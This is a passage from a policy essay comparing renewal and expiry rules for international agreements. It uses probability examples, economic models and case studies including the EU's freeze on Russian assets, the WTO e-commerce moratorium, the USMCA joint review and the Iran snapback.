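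The right to terminate an agreement usually belongs to the executive. Either side can end Taiwan's agreement on a year's notice, but a senator could not send that notice. Congress can pass a law instead. Poneman reminded the 2014 hearing that Congress had suspended the agreement with China this way after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. This is the best evidence that a legislature can control an agreement in the middle of its term. But Congress passed that law only after a massacre, and a president who opposed it could have vetoed it.

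None of these powers fully replaces a required vote. Budgets come closest when an organization is expensive, while reports and termination rights depend on busy members taking the initiative. The case for a required vote is therefore stronger for an agreement like the one with Vietnam, which costs little and attracts little attention, than for a laboratory that needs funding every year.

A state can also add its own vote to an agreement that renews automatically, as the Senate tried to do in 2014, but the vote has to come early enough that the government can still give notice to stop the renewal if the vote fails. Suppose a joint AI lab's agreement renewed for five years unless a member gave twelve months' notice. If a member's parliament voted against continuing six months before the end of the term, its government would already have missed the deadline. The country would be bound for another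 five years by an agreement that its own law forbade it to carry out.

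## When members disagree or fail to act

A country can miss a deadline and end up with an outcome that nobody chose. This can happen because its parliament votes too late, or because of an election, a coalition dispute or a minister's resignation. The renewal rule determines how much damage a missed deadline does, and a simple calculation shows that the damage can be large.

### Five members at one deadline

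Suppose five states have an agreement nearing the end of its term. Each has an 85 percent chance of supporting continuation, a 5 percent chance of opposing it and a 10 percent chance of being unable to decide in time. These figures are invented. Suppose also that each state's position is independent of the others'.

Suppose the agreement ends unless all five members vote to extend it, and each has an independent 85 percent chance of supporting extension. The chance that it survives is 0.85⁵, or about 44 percent. The group is therefore more likely than not to lose the agreement, even though each member very probably wants to continue.

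If the agreement instead renews unless any one member gives notice, an undecided member does not prevent renewal, because it sends no notice. Each member then lets the agreement continue with probability 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95, so the probability that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

The table adds two rules that take away a single member's power to end the agreement for everyone.

| Rule | What has to happen | Calculation | Probability |
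|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous reauthorization | All five support | 0.85⁵ | 44% |
| Automatic renewal that any one notice can stop | Nobody opposes | 0.95⁵ | 77% |
| Reauthorization by three of five | Three, four or five support | 13.8% + 39.2% + 44.4% | 97% |
| Automatic renewal with individual exit | At most one member leaves, so at least four remain | 77.4% + 20.4% | 98% |

Changing the default from expiry to renewal adds 33 percentage points. Keeping expiry as the default but lowering the required votes from five to three adds 53 points.

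The last two rules score almost the same but have different consequences for the members. Under majority reauthorization, a member that voted against continuing stays in unless it has a separate right to withdraw. Under individual exit, the lab loses that member and whatever it contributed.

### Why silence accounts for the difference

Let s be the chance that a member supports continuation, o the chance that it opposes and u the chance that it cannot decide in time, so that s + o + u = 1. Unanimous reauthorization succeeds with probability s⁵, and automatic renewal that any one member can stop by giving notice succeeds with probability (s + u)⁵. If every member can decide in time, u is zero and both formulas become s⁵, so the two rules differ only in how they count a member that cannot decide.

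With the original figures, at least one member opposes continuation at 23 percent of deadlines, and the agreement ends under either rule. At another 33 percent, no member is opposed but at least one is undecided. Unanimous reauthorization ends the agreement in these cases too, so about three-fifths of its failures happen without any opposition.

Whether silence should count as consent depends on what the undecided members would have chosen with more time. If they favored continuation by 17 to 1, as the members who decided did, all five members would support continuation at 75 percent of deadlines. Automatic renewal would then continue the agreement against at least one member's wishes at about 2 percent of deadlines, while reauthorization would end an agreement that all five wanted at 31 percent.

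If the undecided members would instead have split evenly, all five members would support continuation at only 59 percent of deadlines. Automatic renewal would wrongly continue the agreement at 18 percent of deadlines, and reauthorization would wrongly end it at 15 percent. So the argument for automatic renewal is strong when most silent governments are willing to continue but short of time, as in the nuclear talks between South Africa and the United States, and much weaker when governments are silent because they are reluctant.

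An unwanted renewal is also easier to correct than an accidental lapse. A member that missed its chance to stop a renewal can give notice before the next deadline. Members that let an agreement lapse need a new one, and South Africa still had no new agreement almost four years after its old one lapsed.

### Five deadlines in a row

If the members face the same odds at five successive deadlines, an agreement that needs unanimous reauthorization has about a 2 percent chance (0.44⁵) of surviving all five. The chance is about 28 percent if the agreement renews automatically unless any one member gives notice, and 87 percent if three of the five members can reauthorize it.

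Individual exit needs a different calculation because a member that leaves does not return at the next deadline. After five deadlines, there is a 68 percent chance that at least four of the original members remain and a 92 percent chance that at least three do. A group that would accept three members faces little risk from this rule, but an organization that needs all five members' money may struggle after the second departure.

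Longer terms help because they bring fewer deadlines. If the same number of years contained two deadlines instead of five, the chance of survival would rise from 2 to 20 percent under unanimous reauthorization, and from 28 to 60 percent under automatic renewal. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of longer terms, since more can go wrong between deadlines that are further apart.

The 2 percent figure is also too low because it is calculated as if governments formed their positions afresh at each deadline. A member that supported the last renewal will probably support the next. If positions never changed, an agreement that survived its first deadline would survive the rest, and the figures after five deadlines would still be 44 and 77 percent. Real agreements should fall between these extremes.

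### Shared crises and withheld votes

The members' positions are also unlikely to be independent, since a war or a recession can turn several governments against an agreement at once. In the extreme case, where all five always take the same position, both forms of reauthorization succeed 85 percent of the time and both forms of automatic renewal succeed 95 percent of the time.

In a less extreme example, four deadlines in five are calm, and each member then has a 95 percent chance of supporting continuation, a 1 percent chance of opposing it and a 4 percent chance of being undecided. The fifth falls in a crisis, when the chances are 45, 21 and 34 percent respectively. The average chances are the same as before, but the results differ.

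| Rule | Independent positions | Calm and crisis deadlines together | Crisis deadlines alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous reauthorization | 44% | 62% | 2% |
| Automatic renewal that any one notice can stop | 77% | 82% | 31% |
| Reauthorization by three of five | 97% | 88% | 41% |
| Automatic renewal with individual exit, at least four remain | 98% | 94% | 72% |

Shared crises improve the agreement's average odds of survival under the two rules that let one member end it, because problems are concentrated at a few deadlines instead of spread over many. But they make majority reauthorization less safe than it first appeared, since a majority can outvote one or two reluctant members but not four. In a crisis, individual exit is the only one of these rules that gives the agreement a better than even chance of survival.

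Members may also withhold their votes to win concessions. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, a member wants to continue in 85 but withholds its vote in 10 of those. Unanimous reauthorization would then go through without a struggle only 0.75⁵ of the time, or 24 percent. Late deals would save the agreement in many of the other cases, but any of those deals could fail.

Under automatic renewal, a member gains no concessions by staying silent, so one that wants to bargain has to give notice that it is leaving. If every such member did this, the chance of an undisturbed renewal would fall from 77 to 44 percent. Turkey did it over its oil pipeline with Iraq, but other governments may hesitate to announce publicly that they are leaving an arrangement they want to keep, so the true figure is probably between the two.

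### Spending that continues until someone changes it

The calculation so far treats each deadline as a separate event. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, by Bowen, Chen and colleagues, studies what happens when members know that their current decision will also be the default for the next one. It compares two ways for a legislature to fund a program. Mandatory spending stays in effect until lawmakers change it. Discretionary spending needs a new agreement each period, and without one the program gets nothing.

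If the parties cannot agree on this year's budget, the program receives the same amount as last year under the mandatory rule and nothing under the discretionary one. The mandatory rule therefore resembles automatic renewal, and the discretionary rule resembles reauthorization.

In the basic version of the model, two parties divide a fixed budget each period, indefinitely. They can spend it on a public good, which both value, or on payments to their own side. The party in power makes a proposal, and the other party accepts or refuses. Under discretionary spending, the other party gets nothing if it refuses, so it will accept a poor offer. Under mandatory spending, it can refuse and keep the previous period's public good.

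Under mandatory spending, a party in power that expects to lose it soon has a reason to fund the public good generously now, because the money will still be there when its rival takes over. Mandatory spending leads to more of the public good. Judged before the parties know who will hold power, it also leaves both better off on average if they are patient, power changes hands often, and they value the public good to a similar degree.

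The result is less favorable when the program's value can change over time. Bowen and colleagues found that discretionary spending alone distributes spending poorly across years. Mandatory spending alone can do the same, and can also produce a budget in a given year that both parties would gain from changing. Some flexibility, such as an end date for certain programs or a budget that adjusts to conditions, can remove both problems.

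States also have a motive to insure against a loss of influence. A government that can shape an agreement now but may be outvoted in ten years has good reason to want terms that continue by default. The comparison is weaker in two respects. A legislature can normally make the treasury pay what the law requires, while a state may refuse to pay an international body. The benefits are also clearest when the parties value the common project similarly, which is when deadlock is least likely.

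### How a lasting default divides members

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, reach a less reassuring result. A 2011 version of the paper describes a model in which the players' preferences change over time, their interests partly overlap, and their last agreement stays in force until they agree on something else.

Suppose two countries run a joint program, and both must consent to any change in its budget. This year conditions are bad, and a cut would benefit each country by 1 unit. Next year there is an even chance that conditions will recover. If they do, the first country would gain 3 units from restoring the budget, but the second would rather keep the cut and could block the change.

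If the old budget returned automatically next year, the first country would accept the cut. If the cut became the new default, the country would refuse, because it would gain 1 unit this year but expect to lose half of 3, or 1.5, next year. Both countries would then keep a budget that is worse for them this year. They agree about present conditions but vote differently because they expect to disagree later.

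Dziuda and Loeper found that players disagree more often when the last agreement becomes the default than when the default comes from outside. Policy also responds too slowly to events. Under some conditions the players never reach an agreement. This can happen even when their preferences are almost the same, if they care enough about the future.

Similarly, before New START expired, some opponents in Washington of another year of limits feared that one extension would create pressure for more. But states can protect themselves better than the two countries in the example by writing an end date into the change. The first country would accept a one-year cut if it could rely on the old budget returning.

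The model therefore supports ensuring that temporary changes actually end, but not necessarily letting the whole agreement expire. Expiry would prevent the current terms from becoming the future default, but it would make having no agreement the default, which may be worse for everyone.

In both models, terms last until someone changes them. The models differ on the value of lasting terms mainly because they involve different dangers. In the basic spending model, a rival may gain power and take the money, so lasting terms protect the program. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, circumstances change, and lasting terms keep the players from adapting. Their warning applies more strongly to a joint AI lab, whose technology could change greatly within a single term, than to an agreement on fishing rights or airport landing slots.

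### Why short terms discourage investment

The length of the term affects what members do long before the deadline. In Harstad's *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, countries emit greenhouse gases and can invest in technology that makes later cuts cheaper. An agreement can limit emissions but can't set how much each country invests. Harstad (2019), in *Dynamic Climate Change Games*, makes the same assumption about emission quotas and investment.

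A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so when the countries renegotiate, the others ask it for deeper cuts, and it loses part of the benefit of its investment. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose a technology costs a country 60 units and will save it 100. Under an agreement that fixes emission limits for a long time, the country keeps the whole saving and gains 40 by investing. If the limits are about to be renegotiated and the country expects to keep only half the saving, it would spend 60 to save 50, so it does not invest.

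Harstad concludes that short-term agreements can be worse than none, because a country without an agreement need not fear that others will take advantage of its investment in a later round of bargaining. A short agreement should also require more of its members than a long one, to make up for their weak incentive to invest. The more each country's technology benefits the others, the longer the agreement should last.

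There is some sign of this behavior in practice. In the European Union's emissions talks, governments that wanted concessions argued that countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy, according to a 2008 New York Times report cited in a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. This shows governments using a partner's past investment against it, but not that Denmark or any other country invested less as a result.

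The Belfer Center brief argues that countries can renegotiate a long agreement once they learn more. It is responding to the usual objection to long commitments, that nobody knows which limits will be right many years ahead. Koremenos similarly argues that uncertain states prefer a limited term. In the model, an agreement that the parties can renegotiate early produces the best possible outcome, because the old terms still protect investors if the talks fail.

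This last result depends on governments keeping their commitments and bargaining efficiently. The New START talks give reason to doubt that they bargain efficiently. A state can also leave a long agreement that has a withdrawal clause, so investors may have less security than the formal length suggests.

The hold-up problem seems likely to affect any joint project in which members build expensive things they cannot easily move or sell. Automatic renewal alone does not solve it. An agreement that renews every year, but that a partner can end on three months' notice, protects an investor for only a little longer than one that expires every year. The investor needs a long period in which the partner cannot reopen the terms.

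### The EU stops renewing its freeze

The European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Kreilinger (2025) explains in *Article 122 TFEU* that all 27 member states then had to agree every six months to keep the freeze and other sanctions in place. If any state had refused, Russia could have taken its money back.

With the invented figures from the five-member example, 27 members would all vote in favor only about 1 percent of the time. Yet the EU renewed the freeze every time, with at least six unanimous votes in a row. If members had voted independently, each would have needed to be 99.6 percent likely to support any given renewal for the group to have even a 50 percent chance of doing this. EU governments clearly behaved differently from the members in the example. They largely shared an aim, and they could pressure a reluctant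 member or offer it something before the deadline.

The EU still decided that the remaining risk was too high. Money returned to Moscow could not easily be frozen again, and European leaders hoped to use the assets to support Ukraine for years. On December 12, 2025, the Council of the European Union, where the national governments vote, imposed a ban with no expiry date on transfers of the assets. Fortune (2025) reported that the purpose was to stop Hungary and Slovakia from blocking the use of the assets for Ukraine.

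To avoid the unanimity rule, the Council relied on the economic emergency provision in Article 122 of an EU treaty. Measures under it need only a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Twenty-five states voted for the measure and two against, according to Espreso's *EU greenlights procedure to permanently freeze Russian assets*.

The freeze now continues until the Council of the European Union ends it. Article 6 of the Council's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) sets three conditions for doing so. Russia must stop its war, pay Ukraine enough for reconstruction, and no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU through its actions in the war. The Council must then amend the regulation, on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

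| | Until December 2025 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If the members do nothing | The freeze ends within six months | The freeze continues |
| Who must agree to continue | All 27 states | Nobody |
| Who must agree to end it | Any one state can refuse to renew | The Commission and a qualified majority |
| Regular review | A vote every six months | A Commission report by December 31, 2026, then every 12 months |

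If members deadlock, the money now stays frozen, whereas before it would have been released. Four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population could block a release that the other 23 wanted as part of a peace settlement. Article 6 is also unclear about what happens if the Council fails to act. One paragraph provides that the measures "shall cease to apply" once Russia meets the conditions, but the next requires the Council to amend the regulation. One member could argue that the freeze had ended automatically, and another that it continued until the Council voted.

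The change has legal and political drawbacks. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called it unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly declared that it should not be a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Kreilinger adds that Article 122 excludes the European Parliament, and that countries that opposed the measure might respond by vetoing other decisions. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is really foreign policy, so the Council had no power to adopt it this way. It warns that this also weakens the assets as security for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine.

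Russia's central bank has challenged the EU's freeze on its assets at the General Court, as Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reported in March. In October the court allowed twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to join the case, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. If the bank wins, the EU will have avoided a small risk at every deadline by taking on a large legal risk.

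Other sanctions on Russia, which still need unanimous renewal, show what the EU wanted to avoid. *Lídri EÚ sa dohodli na predĺžení sankcií voči Rusku o 12 mesiacov* (Teraz.sk, 2026) reports that EU leaders agreed in June 2026 to extend sanctions by twelve months. But in early September Slovakia blocked a proposal to extend sanctions on Russian individuals by the same period, according to *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko* (Machová, 2026).

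Slovakia wanted two businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, removed from the sanctions list. Euronews' *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026) reported that France sided with Slovakia. Kenyon (2026), in *Slovakia Blocks EU Russia Sanctions Rollover*, reported instead that France supported the renewal and offered to drop Usmanov as a compromise. On September 14, a day before the sanctions were due to expire, the members extended them by seven days to continue talking, as HNonline.sk's *EÚ predĺžila sankcie proti ruským občanom o sedem dní* (2026) reported.

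This is the kind of strategic delay that makes unanimous reauthorization less likely. Slovakia's reported demand concerned only two names on a long list, but under the unanimity rule it could put the whole list at risk. Slovakia could not put the freeze on the central bank's assets at risk in the same way, because that freeze no longer had a deadline.

### The WTO moratorium that almost everyone wanted to extend

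Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed in May 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded films and software. They never made this moratorium permanent, so they had to renew it by consensus, usually at ministerial conferences held about every two years. Under WTO practice, a consensus exists if no member present formally objects.

An undecided government therefore does not block a renewal at the WTO, though it would if every member had to vote in favor. But the members still have to adopt a decision, and twice they failed to do so without any dispute over the moratorium itself. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, records that it lapsed when the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 broke down over other matters. Members were able to restore it in 2001 and 2004 because they still agreed on it.

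Later renewals were harder. The moratorium had cost governments little in 1998, when few products were delivered electronically, but as digital trade grew, several developing countries came to see it as a loss of tariff revenue. In 2022 a group including India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block renewal and gave way only in the last days of the conference. The members then agreed that the moratorium would expire on March 31, 2024, unless they extended it. In 2024 they extended it until the next conference or March 31, 2026, whichever came first.

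That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States first asked for a permanent moratorium, then accepted an extension to the end of 2030. India and South Africa stopped insisting that it expire. Brazil and Turkey wanted a two-year extension, as in the past. The remaining dispute was whether to extend the moratorium for two years or nearly five, and the conference ended without a decision. The moratorium expired on March 30.

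According to the US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed on 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked them. Delegates who spoke anonymously to the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of trade liberalization, largely blamed the American strategy for the failure to agree. IISD, a Canadian research institute, notes that formal adoption of a plan for WTO reform also depended on the outcome, so the disagreement over duties prevented that as well.

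Under automatic renewal for two-year terms, the moratorium would probably have survived. Brazil and Turkey would have had the two years they wanted without doing anything. The United States could have stopped the renewal only by giving notice against a moratorium it wanted to make permanent. Because the moratorium had an expiry date, a dispute over the length of its extension ended it altogether, as nearly happened to New START in the autumn of 2020.

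A rule that let any one member stop renewal by giving notice would still be risky in such a large group. If each of the WTO's 166 members had a 1 percent chance of giving notice, independently of the others, the moratorium would be renewed at a given deadline only 19 percent of the time. In 2022, several members openly threatened to block renewal, and one of them might well have given notice under such a rule.

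Since Yaoundé, some members have in effect adopted individual exit by continuing the commitment among themselves. Twenty-three members announced that they would not charge each other duties on electronic transmissions from May 8. A group of 67 members had already decided to apply a wider agreement on electronic commerce on an interim basis, with a duty ban that they expect to be permanent. Both groups interpret the ban as covering the content of a transmission as well as the signal that carries it, an interpretation that some WTO members never accepted.

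They have had less success giving these arrangements the WTO's authority. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the four countries questioned the wider agreement's status in July. Its *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to act as the agreement's official custodian, while the EU defended her right to do so. Members that want to continue without the others may still need the others' consent to use the common institution.

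Turkey announced in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. But Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the WTO's General Council, which can act between conferences, made no decision on the moratorium when it met on October 5 and 6.

The lapse has probably done little immediate harm. Jose thinks governments are unlikely to start charging duties at once, because duties on electronic transmissions are difficult to collect. The moratorium, like New START's warhead limits, also required members only to refrain from something, and they can keep refraining without an agreement.

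## Rules that combine continuation with a required decision

The WTO moratorium expired in March 2026 because its members disagreed about how long to extend it. Three months later, the United States refused to extend the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), but the agreement stayed in force. The required decision comes ten years before the USMCA expires, so a refusal leaves its members time to negotiate or change their minds.

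At a joint review, which is a scheduled meeting, the parties decide whether to extend an agreement that stays in force in the meantime. This requirement is stricter than those in the US nuclear agreements with Singapore and the Philippines, which call only for talks before expiry. It also binds all the parties, whereas S.J. Res. 36 would have required a vote only in the United States.

### The USMCA's review, step by step

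The USMCA replaced an older agreement, NAFTA, on July 1, 2020. No earlier US free trade agreement had a clause like its Article 34.7, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The text, which appears in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, works like an algorithm:

1. The agreement begins with a term of 16 years, so it expires on July 1, 2036.
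2. On July 1, 2026, after six years, the three trade ministers meet for a joint review. Each head of government confirms in writing if the country wishes to extend the agreement for another 16 years.
3. If all three confirm, the extension is automatic. The next review takes place within six years, and the process returns to step 2.
4. If any of them does not confirm, the agreement stays in force with its old expiry date, and the ministers hold a review every year. The three leaders can still extend it at any time by confirming in writing, which restores the six-year cycle.
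5. If they have not done so by July 1, 2036, the agreement ends for all three countries.

The article does not specify whether the extra 16 years count from the review or from the old expiry date. BNN Bloomberg's *What you need to know as the deadline for formally extending CUSMA* (2026) reported that Canada and Mexico, in letters to Washington before the 2026 review, asked for an extension to 2042, which is 16 years after the review. The table also counts from the review and assumes that reviews take place on the latest permitted date.

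| Date | If all three confirm at every review | If one country keeps refusing |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2020 | The agreement enters into force, with expiry in 2036 | The same |
| July 1, 2026 | Expiry moves to 2042 | Expiry stays in 2036 |
| 2027 to 2031 | No review is necessary | A review every year |
| July 1, 2032 | Expiry moves to 2048 | Another annual review |
| 2033 to 2035 | No review is necessary | A review every year |
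| July 1, 2036 | The agreement has 12 years left | The agreement ends |

If all three countries keep confirming, the agreement always has at least ten years left. If one keeps refusing, the agreement has ten years left in 2026, five in 2031 and one in 2035.

Any country can also withdraw on six months' notice under Article 34.6, in which case the agreement continues between the other two. A refusal to extend takes much longer to have an effect, but it eventually ends the agreement for all three. Because of the right to withdraw, a company planning a factory has never had a guarantee that all three countries would remain members for more than six months.

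The clause was a compromise. The first Trump administration had proposed a five-year term, after which the president would decide whether to continue. One of its trade officials argued that this limit would keep agreements from becoming outdated, because governments work on them only under political pressure. Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that the uncertainty would discourage investment. The longer term with an early review gave the United States a regular chance to reopen the agreement and its partners a later expiry date.

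### The United States declines to extend

In June 2026 President Trump said that he was "not looking to renew" the agreement. The ministers met online on July 1. Canada and Mexico confirmed that they wanted another 16 years, but the United States did not. CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026) reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, blamed the US decision on the agreement's "shortcomings" and American trade deficits with both partners, but added that the agreement remained in force.

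The refusal started the cycle of annual reviews and left the 2036 expiry date unchanged. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the three leaders can still grant the full 16-year extension at any time. New START's parties had no such option left in 2026. The USMCA's text is vague about the annual reviews, and by late September the three governments had announced neither a date nor a format for the next one.

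The United States has since negotiated with each neighbor separately. It had held three formal rounds with Mexico by August 12, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* (2026). The institute, an advocacy group that supports Trump's agenda, expected the process to end in either substantial revisions or an impasse leading toward expiry.

Talks with Canada went worse. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reported that Canada walked away from formal trade talks in August. Prime Minister Mark Carney complained that Washington had tried to limit Canada's freedom to make trade agreements with other countries and had insisted on steep vehicle tariffs. Greer disputed parts of this account. The United States then imposed 50 percent tariffs on certain Canadian products, and Canada retaliated.

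The two leaders met in China on November 18, and Carney described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back". The day before, Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, had told a parliamentary committee that the country should prepare for trade with the United States that is not fully tariff-free.

By early December the governments were working on a smaller deal than an extension. *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported Greer's suggestion that all three countries could reach an interim agreement at the G20 summit, although technical work might remain. Barber (2026), in *The Tariff Deal Sheinbaum Wants*, reported that Mexico hoped to sign a deal at the summit, in Florida on December 14 and 15. Mexico wanted lower American tariffs on cars, steel and aluminum, and a promise that Washington would not use a separate trade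 law to impose new ones.

Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said on December 4 that this deal would run alongside the USMCA review and would not replace it (Mejía, 2026, *Acuerdo que se firmará con EU en el G-20 es sobre aranceles*). Even a successful summit might therefore leave the 2036 expiry date unchanged.

The United States still uses the USMCA, which it declined to extend. On October 13, it invoked the agreement's labor mechanism at a textile plant in Guanajuato, Mexico, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026). The mechanism allows action against a single factory over workers' rights.

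### Ten years to agree or ten years of pressure

The day after the refusal, Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) called the first review a procedural success. On this view, the clause exists mainly to make governments examine and defend the agreement regularly, and the distant expiry date gives them a reason to do so. NAFTA had no such review. After approving it, Congress rarely discussed it except when disputes arose, and by 2016 both major presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it.

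American law adds to this scrutiny by requiring the trade representative to report to congressional committees at least 180 days before a six-year review and, if a country has refused to extend, at least 70 days before each annual review. After a refusal, Congress therefore receives a report every year instead of every six years. The quality of these reports is less certain, since Greer gave the first one at closed-door briefings in December 2025 and some members asked for a written version.

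The ten remaining years also protect the agreement from bad timing, which nearly ended New START in 2021. Americans will elect a president in 2028 and 2032, and either winner could extend the USMCA with a letter if Canada and Mexico still wanted to extend it.

But regular attention did not keep the review focused on the agreement. Brookings found that tariffs imposed under other laws, migration, fentanyl and border security dominated much of the public discussion, leaving less room for issues such as digital trade, artificial intelligence and critical minerals. It blamed how governments used the review and saw no need to redesign it. But the clause seems partly responsible, because any government whose consent is necessary for an extension can ask for something unrelated in return, as Slovakia reportedly did over the EU's sanctions list, and Article 34.7 does not prevent this.

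Critics can also argue that the clause rewards refusal. When the United States refused on July 1, it lost nothing immediately because it kept every benefit of the agreement. It can refuse again each year, and its partners have more to fear each time because less of the term is left. In *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?*, Baker Pineda (2026) warned that what Mexico concedes now for tariff relief could become the baseline for later talks on North America, the same danger that Dziuda and Loeper's model describes.

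It is hard to judge how much of the pressure comes from the clause. The tariffs on Canadian and Mexican goods rest on separate American laws, and Washington could have imposed them even if it had extended the agreement. It could also have threatened to withdraw on six months' notice, even if the agreement had no expiry date. The review gave Washington a fixed occasion to make demands and an extension to withhold, but the size of the American market probably matters more than either.

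### What happened to investment and trade

The central banks of Canada and Mexico expected the review to hold back investment. In October 2025 the Bank of Canada (2025) listed the review and unpredictable American tariffs as sources of uncertainty. Global News (2025) reported that by December the bank thought this uncertainty would "likely weigh on business investment". Canadian business investment was still flat in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Mexico's central bank expected weak investment until at least the second half of 2026 for similar reasons, according to Newsquawk's *Banxico Quarterly Report*.

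The Centro de Estudios de las Finanzas Públicas (2026), a research office of Mexico's Congress, reported that total investment in Mexico was 3.5 percent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The review is only one possible cause. IMEF (2026), an association of Mexican finance executives, counted 19 consecutive months of falling fixed investment up to May and traced the start of the decline to Mexico's constitutional reforms.

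Trade did not suffer in the same way. Mexican exports were 34.4 percent higher in June 2026 than in June 2025, according to an August bulletin from the Centro de Estudios de las Finanzas Públicas. Mexico News Daily's *Banxico ups Mexico’s annual GDP growth forecast to 1.5%* (2026) reported that the central bank raised its growth forecast for the year from 1.1 to 1.5 percent because the economy grew faster than expected in the second quarter.

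Companies that kept using their existing factories but hesitated to build new ones would produce this pattern of weak investment and strong exports. Harstad's hold-up problem would have a similar effect, but the constitutional reforms or the tariffs could also explain the pattern. The figures cover the months up to the decision, so they can show at most how companies behaved while they waited for it, not the effect of the refusal.

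The worst effects on investment may come later. A car plant that needs eight years to repay its cost fits within the agreement's remaining term in 2026 but would not in 2029. If the annual reviews keep failing, the agreement will gradually become more like the short-term agreements that Harstad warns against, despite its long initial term.

### A vote that a veto could not block

In July 2015 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear deal between Iran and Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and in return the Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed in earlier resolutions.

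The Western governments wanted a way to bring the sanctions back if Iran broke the deal. Under the Security Council's ordinary rules, this would take nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked it alone. The drafters therefore had the Council vote, after a complaint, on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If the vote failed, the relief would end, so a permanent member could use its veto to stop it but not to preserve it.

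The procedure, usually called "snapback", is in paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution. Any country that participated in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. If no Council member proposed a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, its president had to propose one. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution within thirty days of the complaint, the old sanctions returned automatically. No court or inspector had to confirm that the complaint was justified.

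This power would end on October 18, 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. On that date the resolution would expire and the old sanctions would disappear permanently, unless they had already returned. Sanctions relief therefore continued by default and eventually became permanent if nobody complained, but a complaint reversed the default, so that the relief ended unless the Council acted.

The first attempt to use the procedure failed. The United States had left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was in breach. It argued that it could still do so because the resolution listed it by name among the participants. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and most governments treated the notification as having no effect. A rule that gives a single party so much power needs to specify whether a party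 keeps that power after leaving the agreement.

### The snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany were still participants. In the summer of 2025 they offered to postpone the October deadline by up to six months if Iran returned to negotiations, restored inspectors' access and accounted for its stock of highly enriched uranium. They did not get the assurances they wanted, and on August 28 they notified the Council. Waiting another month would have been risky because the resolution might have expired before the thirty days ended.

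| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| August 28 | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council, and the thirty days begin |
| September 19 | The Council votes on continuing the relief: 4 in favor, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| September 26 | The Council votes on a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension: 4 in favor, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| September 27 | The thirty days end at midnight GMT, and the three European governments treat the sanctions as restored |
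| October 18 | The resolution would have expired if no snapback had taken place |

The September 19 resolution failed because it received only four of the nine votes it needed, not because of a veto. Asking the Council to continue the relief, rather than to restore sanctions, still mattered. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore sanctions, even if all nine countries that voted against the relief had supported it.

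Both sides had been willing to accept a six-month delay, but the Europeans wanted Iran to meet their conditions first, while Russia and China proposed a delay without them. The United States and Russia were similarly close over New START in October 2020, but the default then threatened something both valued. In 2025 the default gave the Europeans what they wanted if the talks failed, so they had less reason to compromise.

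Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had not properly completed the deal's dispute procedure before going to the Council, and had lost the right to complain by not keeping their promises on sanctions. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. In October, Iran, Russia and China told the United Nations that they considered the resolution to have expired on schedule.

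The resolution's text gives the Europeans a strong case on the vote itself, since it requires only a notification and thirty days without a new resolution. Whether they were still entitled to notify is less clear, because the resolution also refers to the deal and its dispute procedure. There was no judge that all sides accepted, so governments acted on their own interpretations. The European Union restored its sanctions within days, while Russia refused to recognize the UN measures. The reversed vote prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but it could not make either country enforce them.

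### What each design protects

Article 34.7 and Resolution 2231 both combine continuation with a required decision, but they differ on all five choices that a renewal rule requires.

| Choice | USMCA | Resolution 2231 |
|---|---|---|
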